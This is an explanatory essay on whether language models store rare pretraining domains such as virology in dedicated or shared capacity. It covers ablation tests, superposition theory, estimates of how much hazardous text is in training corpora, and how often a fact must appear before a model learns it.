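# Whether Rare Pretraining Domains Get Dedicated or Shared Capacity in Language Models

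## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages, and by learning to predict them, the model picks up grammar, history, programming and a good deal of science. A small part of the collection covers subjects that could help someone cause mass harm, such as how certain viruses become more transmissible or how to break into a computer network. Many developers would like models that lack this knowledge and keep the rest. One way to get them would be to find where a trained model stores the dangerous knowledge and delete it.

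Whether virology can be removed from a model without damaging its other knowledge depends on how the model stores material that was rare in its training data. It might store virology in parts of the network that do almost nothing else (dedicated capacity), which would make clean removal at least possible. Or it may store virology in parts also used for chemistry, medicine and ordinary English (shared capacity), in which case any removal would damage some of those too. Rarity could plausibly lead to either arrangement.

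### How a training step writes text into a network

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its computation depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing biology text from training data.

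Like most current language models these are transformers, stacks of similar blocks, in this case 32. Each block has two parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the present one: in a sentence about Marie Curie, a head might bring the name forward to the point where the model has to predict a birthplace. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists of neurons. Neuron *i* takes the model's current internal state *x*, here a list of 4,096 numbers, computes an activation

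*aᵢ* = *f*(*wᵢ* · *x*)

and adds *aᵢvᵢ* back into the state. The parameters *wᵢ* fix which states the neuron responds to, and *vᵢ* fixes what it contributes when it does.

Training needs a score for bad predictions. The loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and one in a thousand costs 6.9. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A training step computes the gradient over a batch of text and moves all the parameters a little against it:

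*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) − *η* × gradient

where *θ* stands for the parameters and *η* is a small step size. In *Deep Ignorance* a batch holds about 4.2 million tokens, and 119,209 steps take the model through 500 billion.

Nothing in this procedure assigns a document to an address. A passage on Ebola contributes a few hundred terms to a sum of four million, and the sum moves the parameters. But the contribution does not spread evenly either. For neuron *i*, the gradient for *vᵢ* is *aᵢ* times the gradient at the block's output, so a neuron with zero activation on a passage gets no change to its output weights from that passage. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, exploit this when they switch off chosen neurons while the model reads ordinary text, which keeps the ordinary text from updating them. (Real optimisers add momentum and a slow decay of the weights, so even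 an idle parameter drifts a bit.)

### Three meanings of "rare"

A fact or passage can be rare because it has a low exposure count, meaning it appears only a few times in the training text. A subject can be rare because it has a small domain share, which is the fraction of all training tokens that belong to it. A text can also be atypical, meaning it is unlike the rest of the corpus. A string of random characters, for example, is atypical however often it appears.

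Count and share come apart because corpora are so large. Take one of 10 trillion tokens, which is smaller than the 15.2 trillion behind the Swiss Apertus models, whose training text Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues partly indexed in *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025). A domain with a share of 0.1% still has

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000,000,000 tokens,

or ten million pages of a thousand tokens each. For comparison, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts the whole of Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. By share, then, Wikipedia is rare. Yet a well-known fact in it may have an enormous exposure count, since thousands of other pages repeat it, while a village's date of incorporation may appear once.

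Altemir Mariñas and colleagues reported raw counts of dangerous terms instead of their prevalence because earlier research ties memorisation to how often something occurs, not to its share of the corpus. If that is right, a domain's share is a poor guide to what a model has learned and a poor basis for applying results from small experiments to large models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train on about 40 million tokens of virology and 16 billion tokens of general text, which makes virology about 0.25% of the corpus. The same share of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be 25 billion tokens, over six hundred times as much virology.

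Exposure counts also depend partly on the developer's choices. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) follows Dolma 3 in repeating high-quality documents two to seven times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates and near-duplicates to limit memorisation.

### What would count as dedicated capacity

Suppose someone claims that a model stores its knowledge of virology in a set of units *S* (neurons, attention heads or single parameters). Three tests are relevant to this claim, and all of them use ablation, which means setting units to zero and seeing what the model loses. A natural baseline is a second model trained without any virology text.

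- *S* is **necessary** if ablating it raises the loss on virology to about the level of that second model.
- *S* is **specific** if the same ablation hardly changes the loss on anything else.
- *S* is **sufficient** if the model still handles virology when *S* and the general-purpose machinery stay in place and every other specialised unit goes.

A test of sufficiency has to include the model's general machinery, because no set of virology units can work without the units that process English. In Roland and colleagues' design, each MLP layer sums the outputs of a large core, which is always on, and small modules that an operator can switch on or off. A virology module passes the test if the model can handle virology with only the core and that module on.

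Each test rules out cases that the others miss. Units that carry basic grammar are necessary for virology but not specific to it. A neuron that never fires passes the specificity test, because ablating it harms nothing, but it stores nothing. A set of units can also be necessary and specific but not sufficient, which is harder to notice. It might hold one link in the retrieval of virology facts while the facts are stored elsewhere. Ablating the set would then appear to remove the facts completely, but a little further training could rebuild the link.

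Under this definition, dedicated units can be spread across the network. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserve 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in every block of a small transformer, and that set could still be dedicated in the full sense. Conversely, a single layer that matters a great deal for virology may matter just as much for law.

These are all matters of degree, and the measurements can mislead. Loss after ablation can be high merely because the damaged model gives extremely low probabilities to the relevant tokens, so Shilov and colleagues recalibrate the output probabilities before they compare losses. How specific a method appears also depends on what else one tests. O'Brien and colleagues test general knowledge on 53 subjects outside biology and test high-school and college biology separately, because a method could damage knowledge of biology without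 affecting the other subjects.

### Finding knowledge and removing it

A researcher who notices that some neurons fire on text about viruses has found a correlation. Ablation may then show that those neurons are necessary for knowledge of viruses, but also for immunology. In that case the researcher has located the knowledge but cannot remove it cleanly. Data filtering, which deletes the text before training, instead keeps the knowledge out of the model without showing where it would have been stored.

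Removal also has to last through further training. Circuit breaking, one of the methods O'Brien and colleagues test, retrains a finished model to disrupt how it internally processes chosen text. It lowered scores on hazardous biology about as well as filtering did. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, not selected for dangerous material, then rapidly undid the effect of circuit breaking but not of filtering. The knowledge had therefore survived circuit breaking in some form. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes the same contrast between filtering and unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge.

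Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from the failures of unlearning methods that models are not organised in a way that makes it easy to remove specific knowledge precisely after training. That may well be true, but the failures alone do not establish it. An unlearning method can fail because the knowledge is stored in units that also serve other purposes, or because the method did not change the units that held it.

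### Four cases

The terms are easier to hold on to with examples. The lengths below are assumptions for illustration, in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

| Case | Exposure count | Share of the corpus | Atypical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of 100 tokens, repeated 128 times | 128 | 1 token in 780 million | Yes |
| Ordinary story of 500 tokens, repeated 128 times | 128 | 1 token in 156 million | No |
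| Obscure fact, one 20-token sentence in three documents | 3 | 1 token in 170 billion | No |
| The virology literature, assumed to be 0.1% | From one to very many, depending on the fact | 1 token in 1,000 | Partly, in vocabulary |

The random string is the best candidate for dedicated capacity. It and other text are no help in predicting each other, so units that store it have no other use. The story has the same exposure count, but most of its words follow from English grammar and from how stories usually go. The model needs to store only the details that don't, such as a name or an odd plot turn. Experiments with repeated stories test whether even those details are stored in units of their own. If they are not, deleting the story means damaging the model's ability to write others.

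An obscure fact, such as the birthplace of a minor official, is smaller still. The model presumably recalls it with the same mechanism it uses for birthplaces in general. A test of whether a cut to the model affects only that fact therefore has to include other people's birthplaces, because almost any cut would pass a test that covered only arithmetic and French.

Virology differs in kind from the other three because it includes thousands of facts, which appear anywhere from once to many times in training, along with habits of reasoning, a vocabulary, and much general biology. Some parts of it could have dedicated units while others do not. Some of the sharing also comes from the subject rather than the network. Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. If two tasks need the same fact, a developer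 cannot delete it for one and keep it for the other, however the neurons are arranged.

### How much of the training text is hazardous

Hazardous knowledge in language models is usually measured with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners built it to measure such knowledge and to help develop ways of unlearning it. It has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, all multiple-choice with four options, and a separate cybersecurity section. It is a proxy because its questions typically test harmless knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge, such as which viral vectors can enter both dividing and non-dividing cells.

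Capable models do well on the benchmark. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores between 78% and 86% for four open models on the biology part. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, and that three language models got at least half the questions right when shown only the answer options. They therefore rely on a subset of 868 questions that resist such shortcuts. Their unfiltered model scored 43% on this subset, and their most strictly filtered model scored 35%.

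The same study is the best starting point for estimating the share of hazardous text. The first stage of its filter uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers that experts had marked as proxy material. This stage flags any document containing two or more of the terms, and it flagged 8.42% of about 410 million web documents. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy material.

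To build the second stage of the filter, a trained classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model judge about 75,000 flagged web documents, and by their counts it labelled roughly 11% as proxy material. If those documents were a fair sample, proxy material makes up a little under 1% of the corpus (8.42% × 0.11). Multiplying 8.42% by the test-set figure of 0.44 would give 3.7%, but this estimate is less reliable because the test set is not representative of the web. More than a third of its documents are proxy material, far more than on the web, and many of the rest are biology papers or web pages the blocklist had already flagged.

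Even the two-stage filter removed some unexpected documents, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues say they preferred to remove too much. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same work, EleutherAI predicts that better filters could achieve more while removing far less.

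Minder and colleagues provide a second estimate, which covers all harmful text, not only text about weapons. Their classifier rated 4.7% of the documents in a large sample of Dolma 3 as harmful and 1.0% as severely harmful. They had a stronger model recheck 975 of the "severe" documents, and it rated about 2.7% of them as severe and 61% as benign. The false positives included source code, chemical safety sheets and records of who owns a web domain. If those ratings are correct, about 0.03% of all documents in the sample are severely harmful, plus perhaps another 0.01% that the classifier rated as less severe. The stronger model did not check documents the classifier had rated harmless, so the true figure could be higher.

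Counting words has the same weakness as a blocklist. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched 8.6 trillion tokens for 17 chemicals linked to weapons or explosives and found nearly three million English documents that mention at least one. Most mentioned everyday substances such as glycerine and nitric acid. The names with hardly any innocent use appeared in substantial numbers of non-English documents, which a filter built on English text would probably miss.

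Shares of documents also only approximate shares of tokens. Rathi and Radford stress that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. Within hazardous documents, some tokens matter much more than others. *Bergson* (2026) trained a model on a mix of mostly WMDP's biology papers, then repeated the training without the 10% of tokens it had estimated to be most influential. Loss on the biology questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when it dropped a random 10%.

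Developers of commercial models have published little that would narrow the range. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons text. The filter cut accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, but the paper gives no figure for how much text it removed. The public numbers suggest, roughly, that filters flag 5 to 8% of documents, that proxy biology makes up perhaps 1%, and that text a careful reader would call severely harmful makes up a few hundredths of a percent. At 0.03%, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would still contain three billion tokens of severely harmful text.

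### Two rival arguments

The case that rare material gets dedicated capacity runs as follows.

1. Text on a rare subject has unusual words and contexts, so its gradients differ from those of common text.
2. A passage mainly changes the parameters that are active while the model reads it.
3. Common text seldom activates those parameters, so later training leaves them alone.
4. Knowledge of the rare subject therefore collects in parameters with little other use, and ablating them removes the subject and not much else.

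The first premise fits a random string far better than a virology paper, most of whose sentences are ordinary scientific English. The second follows from the gradient formula above, at least for a neuron's output weights. The third is the most doubtful. In a run like that of *Deep Ignorance*, a string repeated 128 times at even intervals would appear once in about 930 steps, and any step in between could overwrite what the model had learned from it.

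The case for sharing starts from scarcity.

1. A network has fewer neurons and directions than there are things worth storing.
2. Two features can use overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition, and this does harm mainly when both are active at once. Two unrelated features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens coincide on one token in a million.
3. Training lowers the average loss, and a subject with a share of 0.1% contributes only about a thousandth of that average, so giving it room of its own gains little.
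4. Rare features therefore overlap with others. A cut wide enough to remove them takes other things too, and a narrower cut leaves some of them behind.

How scarce capacity is depends on the model's size and how much it has to store, so the first premise may weaken as models grow. Under the second premise, virology features would interfere with one another more if they shared capacity, because they tend to be active in the same documents. They would interfere less with features of unrelated subjects. If training finds this lower-interference arrangement, removing capacity used for virology could damage the model's abilities in unrelated subjects that nobody thought to test.

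The two arguments rely on different kinds of rarity, so they could both be right. The argument for dedication depends on text being atypical, while the argument for sharing depends on features being seldom active, which can happen even in text that looks entirely normal. A model could store a random string in a few dedicated neurons and an obscure birthplace in neurons shared with many others. Virology fits neither pattern well. It makes up a small share of the training data, but its central facts appear very many times. Its vocabulary is distinctive, but much of its content is also medicine.

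## What theory says about when rare features share capacity

The argument for sharing is that two features can use overlapping directions with little harm if they are seldom active together. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a model could usefully track, such as whether a passage is in French or whether the current token is part of a gene's name. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used a network small enough to test the argument.

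### The toy model

The network receives a list *x* of *n* feature values, compresses it into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*) = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*)

Each feature has its own column in the matrix *W*, and that column, *Wᵢ*, is the direction the network uses for it. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable offsets, the biases. The data are synthetic. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss adds up the squared errors, each weighted by the feature's importance *Iᵢ*:

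*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)²

Importance stands in for how much a feature would help with prediction if the model had it. In a language model, these weights follow from the training text, and nobody sets them. A feature's effect on the loss depends on how often it comes up and how much it improves predictions when it does.

Because *n* exceeds *m*, the features can't all have directions at right angles to one another. When most features are active most of the time, the trained network gives each of the *m* most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. As the features become sparser, it stores more than *m* of them, at first by having pairs of less important features share a dimension. The most important features keep their own dimensions longest. This is a problem for the dedication argument, because the toy model dedicates dimensions to the features that matter most to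 the loss, and rarely active features are seldom among them.

### Two features, one dimension

We can work out the smallest case by hand. It has *m* = 1 and two equally important features that are active independently with probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*, and we set the biases to zero.

Suppose first that feature 1 gets the dimension, so *W* = [1, 0]. The network reconstructs feature 1 perfectly and always outputs zero for feature 2. When feature 2 is active, its squared error averages ∫₀¹ *x*² d*x* = 1/3, so the expected loss is *p₂*/3.

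Now suppose the model stores the features in opposite directions, *W* = [1, −1], so that *h* = *x₁* − *x₂*. If only feature 1 is active, *h* is positive, the output for feature 1 is correct, and ReLU sets the negative output for feature 2 to zero. The same works in reverse when only feature 2 is active. Errors occur only when both features are active, because their values partly cancel. If *x₁* is larger, the outputs are *x₁* − *x₂* and 0, and both are wrong by *x₂*. The square of the smaller of two random values averages 1/6, there are two such errors, and both features are active with probability *p₁p₂*. The expected squared error from sharing is therefore *p₁p₂*/3, which is the error from dedication multiplied by *p₁*.

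| Feature 1 active | Feature 2 active | Cost of dedicating to feature 1 | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 0.00033 | 0.00000033 |
| 50% of the time | 0.1% | 0.00033 | 0.00017 |

For two rare features, sharing cuts the loss a thousandfold. With a common partner it only halves the loss, and the rare feature comes off badly: half of its appearances coincide with the common feature, while only one in a thousand of the common feature's appearances coincide with it. Where a network has several dimensions to choose from, then, a rare feature should end up beside other rare features. (A well-chosen bias lowers the cost of dedication to *p₂*/3 − *p₂*²/4, which hardly matters when *p₂* is small.)

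Sharing can still be better when one rare feature is much more important than the other. The loss from sharing is *p₁p₂*(*I₁* + *I₂*)/6, and the loss from dedicating the capacity to feature 1 is *I₂p₂*/3. Sharing therefore has the lower loss unless feature 1 is more than 2/*p₁* − 1 times as important as feature 2. That threshold is 3 if feature 1 is active half the time and 1,999 if it is active 0.1% of the time.

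This is good support for the second premise of the sharing argument, that overlap does little harm when features seldom coincide. The fourth premise, that cutting out a rare feature damages others, is less secure. Setting *h* to zero deletes both features, but changing the −1 in *W* to 0 deletes only feature 2 and leaves feature 1 slightly better represented. This selective deletion is possible because the toy network receives each feature as a separate input with its own column in *W*. In a language model, only tokens have anything similar. The model has to compute a property such as "this passage concerns how a virus enters cells" from many tokens over several layers, and the toy model has no counterpart to the parameters that do this.

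### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Between a whole dimension and none there are fractions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature *i* as

*Cᵢ* = (*Wᵢ* · *Wᵢ*)² / Σⱼ (*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds in its overlap with all the others. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the opposite pair above, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. A feature that the network doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so once they reach that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

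When loss is at its minimum, a little more capacity would lower the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if added capacity still lowers the loss faster than λ as its share reaches one. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would lower the loss more slowly than λ.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out exactly when features share capacity in a network that squares its activations and adds them up. The result depends on a feature's importance *v* and its kurtosis *k*, which is high when the feature is nearly always zero and occasionally large. A feature gets its own dimension if *v* > λ, no capacity if *v* < 2λ/(*k* − 1), and part of a dimension in between. If *k* is 3 or less, no features share. Kurtosis grows as 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the feature is active. For a feature spread evenly around zero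 when active, kurtosis is 1.8/*p*, so the range of importance that leads to sharing spans a factor of only 1.3 at *p* = 0.5 but about 900 at *p* = 0.001.

In that model, however, all features are equally rare. Elhage and colleagues tested what happens when one feature is rarer than the others. They started with five features, each active 5% of the time, stored in two dimensions, and the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. As they made one feature rarer, the directions of the others moved closer to it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the model stopped representing it, and the remaining four features formed two pairs with opposite directions.

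Rarity therefore has two different effects. When all features are rare, they can all share capacity. But a feature that is much rarer than its competitors may get no capacity, not even a shared portion. This second effect supports the third premise of the sharing argument, that giving rare material its own capacity gains little, and goes further than the argument did.

### Whether rare features get stored at all

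Real text has a few very common features and many rare ones. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the toy model on data with this pattern. Feature frequency fell with rank along several curves, including the power law 1/*i*^α that word frequencies roughly follow. They found two regimes. Under weak superposition, the network stores only the most frequent features, about as many as it has dimensions. Under strong superposition, it stores nearly all the features, and their representations overlap.

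Weight decay, a term in training that shrinks every parameter a little at each step, moved the network from one regime to the other. Strong decay gave weak superposition across all the power-law curves tested, from gentle to steep. A feature's frequency therefore determines its priority, while the amount of weight decay determines how many features the network represents. If a virology feature falls below the cut-off, the network doesn't represent it, so there is nothing to remove.

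Under strong superposition, frequent features are still better separated than rare ones. In a model of width *m*, roughly the *m*²/2 most frequent features get directions nearly at right angles to one another, with squared overlaps of about 1/*m*. The remaining features overlap more, and the rarest overlap most. A model with a width of 4,096, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, would have room for about 8.4 million well-separated directions, with a typical overlap of 1/64.

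Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the final internal state into predictions. The squared overlaps between these directions shrank roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as *m* to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the −1 that the toy model gives under strong superposition.

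This is the best evidence here that directions are scarce in real models, which is the first premise of the sharing argument. But it comes from tokens, which are the easiest features to count and probably not the ones that matter for virology. A vocabulary of fifty thousand is also far below the limit of 8.4 million, so a large model's output matrix can't show what happens to features beyond that limit, and nobody knows how many features a language model has. In the main experiments, the toy network reached strong superposition only when the optimiser pushed its directions towards unit length. Language models reach it without such a push, and Liu and colleagues did not study why.

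### Features that occur together

The calculations so far treat features as independent, but the features of a subject are far from independent. In the two-feature example, the loss from sharing depends on the probability that both features are active, which equals *p₁p₂* only if they are independent. Suppose two virology features are each active on 0.1% of inputs, and when one is active, the other is also active half the time. Sharing a dimension then produces a loss of 0.00017, which is about five hundred times the loss if they were independent and the same as the loss from sharing with an independent feature that is active on half of all inputs.

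Elhage and colleagues found this in trained networks, which represented features that always appeared together in perpendicular directions and features that never appeared together in opposite directions. When a network represented two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each group took nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlaps were between features from different groups. If virology worked like this, it would share capacity with unrelated subjects, as the previous section suggested it might.

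Work on actual text suggests that sharing can instead help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to record which of the 10,000 most frequent words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia. Related words ended up pointing in similar directions, and the overlap improved reconstruction. For example, "December" in a text makes "Christmas" more likely, so it is reasonable for the network to treat one as weak evidence of the other. The word "Beatles" is too infrequent to get a nearly independent direction, and the network could hardly reconstruct it from the word alone. With the band members' names and other related words present, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variation. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles".

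On this account, a rare feature shares capacity with other features from the same subject. That would make it easier to delete a whole domain but harder to delete a single fact from it.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because features that occurred together in Elhage and colleagues' experiments also had similar directions when there were too few dimensions to keep them at right angles. Prieto and colleagues saw distinct clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800, and the clusters came back when they added weight decay. Since language models have too few dimensions for their features and mostly train with weight decay, clustering seems more likely in them. This may not hold for rare domains, though, because the features Prieto and colleagues studied were the 10,000 most frequent words, and recording which words are present is much simpler than knowing virology.

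### Storing examples instead of features

A network can also store whole training examples. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the toy model on a limited set of *T* examples. The model had two hidden dimensions, and the data had 10,000 features, each active 0.1% of the time. With small training sets, the feature directions looked disordered, but the positions of the examples formed a regular polygon with *T* corners, each example taking up 2/*T* of a dimension. With large training sets, the network instead stored five of the features as a pentagon. At training set sizes between these two ranges, it did badly on new data.

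The changeover seems to depend on how often each feature appears. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found that networks learned general features once each had appeared about ten times, regardless of sparsity. Jermyn also repeated individual examples within a large training set. When one example appeared five times among 30,000, the network stored it along with four general features instead of the usual five. When Jermyn repeated more than five different examples, the network stored five of them and no general features.

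As the dedication argument predicts, the network stores the random string from the previous section as a unit, separately from anything general, but the string need not have its own neurons. Henighan and colleagues point out that using one neuron per memorised sequence would be very wasteful, and that memorised sequences are ideal for superposition because no two occur at once. By that reasoning, a random string shares capacity with other memorised strings, and a cut that removed it would damage those strings but not grammar. The polygons also appeared most clearly when the examples had almost nothing in common, which is true of random strings but not of stories or virology papers.

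The third premise of the dedication argument was that later training leaves rare material alone. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) derives when that is true for a simple network that learns one task after another. If the second task activates none of the first task's features, those features receive no gradient and change only by fading under weight decay. Features that both tasks activate are at risk, most of all when the tasks need them for conflicting purposes. The string would therefore survive between its repetitions, apart from decay, while the features of a virology paper would keep moving because ordinary medical text activates many of them. But the derivation adjusts each feature's direction separately. In a real network, one parameter affects many directions, so the proof assumes away some of the sharing in dispute.

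### Why rare cases are worth storing

Under the sharing argument, a subject that makes up 0.1% of the training data barely affects the average loss. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why it is wrong to apply this reasoning to every rare subject in turn.

Feldman studies classification, such as labelling photographs. Each class is a mixture of many small groups (birds of one species seen from below, say), and the group sizes have a long tail. In a training set of *n* examples, some groups will appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that they will never matter again, while others have a frequency of around 1/*n* and are likely to turn up in future data. A learner can't tell from one example which kind of group it came from, so it has to memorise both kinds to do well on the second. In a long-tailed distribution, groups of the second kind together make up a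 large share of the data.

Feldman gives figures for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, with the *i*-th most common group having a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group, and each example the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/*n* to its expected error. With ten equally common labels, a learner that memorises none of them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible, whose error is about 15%. (0.17 × 0.47 is 0.08, and blind guessing recovers a tenth of that.)

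The result assumes that the learner has unlimited capacity and that the label of a single example is hard to infer from the other data. The second assumption holds for a person's birthplace but mostly not for the next word in a virology paper. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describes a later information-theoretic version of the argument and says it is unclear how well such settings generalize to more typical datasets.

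Feldman's argument gives a reason for models to store rare cases, but not to store them in any particular place. Feldman counts an example as memorised if the model is much more likely to get it right when the example was in the training data, a definition based only on behaviour. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that models may combine memorised rare cases to handle new ones. If they do, other abilities depend on the stored cases, and deleting those cases does more damage to the model.

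### How many facts fit

How scarce capacity is depends on how much information each parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this by training models on invented biographies. They drew every attribute at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. For example, a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, or one birth date in eight parameters. When each fact appeared 100 times, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter.

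Later estimates vary with what the models had to memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports about 3.6 bits for random sequences, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits on their larger sets. When some facts appeared far more often than others, the models needed about the same width, provided that training lasted long enough for the rarest facts to appear many times too. A fact's small share of the data did not by itself increase the capacity needed to store it.

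At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. This seems to weaken the first premise of the sharing argument, at least for plain facts in large models.

Models can still store rare facts poorly. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge than without the junk, at 100 appearances per fact. Adding a marker to the start of each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two. The same network could therefore hold about ten times more than it did without the marker, so a lack of capacity can't fully explain the loss.

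None of these totals shows where in a model the capacity lies, and the largest of Basareh and colleagues' experiments shows why guessing is risky. Their model stored 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities using internal states of roughly 19 numbers, so every dimension served thousands of entities. Yet 99% of the parameters were in a table with one row per entity or relation, and almost every row belonged to a single entity. The entities therefore shared dimensions, even though most of the parameters were dedicated to single entities. Language models have such a table too, but its rows belong to tokens, and most names and technical terms consist of several tokens that other words also use.

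## How often a fact must appear before a model learns it

A rare fact can sit in dedicated or shared capacity only if the model has learned it. The toy networks of the previous section dropped features that were much rarer than the features they competed with. Language models also fail to learn some rare facts, and several groups have tried to measure how many times a model must see a fact to learn it.

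### Counting relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) gave an early answer in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each of a set of trivia questions, they counted the relevant documents in the training text of several models. A document is relevant to the question of where Dante was born, for example, if it mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. These counts overstate how often the models saw each fact, because only a third of the 300 relevant documents the team sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

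People who were given the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on the rare questions, because the first had hardly learned those answers either.

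BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose only linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on these questions.

### A formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and whether its details were right, and a language model judged its relevance. (Smith co-founded the checking service. The other four authors tested it against human reviewers, and it never passed an invented reference as real.) The average score for a topic, from 0 to 1, follows

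quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The coefficients come from 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters in four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). The formula accounts for 60% of the variance across the 384 pairs of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42%.

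DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was not among those 16 models, so we can use it as a test. Climate change has about 1.2 million works, which gives

*z* = 1.48 × 3.20 + 0.46 × 6.08 − 5.19 = 2.35

and a predicted quality of 0.91. The model scored 0.90. Rural school dropout has 32 works, which gives a prediction of 0.56, and the model scored only 0.43. The formula therefore works well at the common end here and is too optimistic at the rare end. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Smith and colleagues found that models of this type fall below the curve.

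The coefficients imply that a model ten times larger does as well on a topic with about 1/1,600 as many works, but predictions far outside the tested range are uncertain. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, while the rounded coefficients above give 33 trillion. Moving the first coefficient up or down by its standard error of 0.09, with the others fixed, gives a range of 18 to 65 trillion.

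*S* is also closer to a domain's share than to an exposure count, because a topic with more papers has more facts to learn as well as more repetition of the main ones. Citation counts are a closer measure of exposure. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled more obscure papers.

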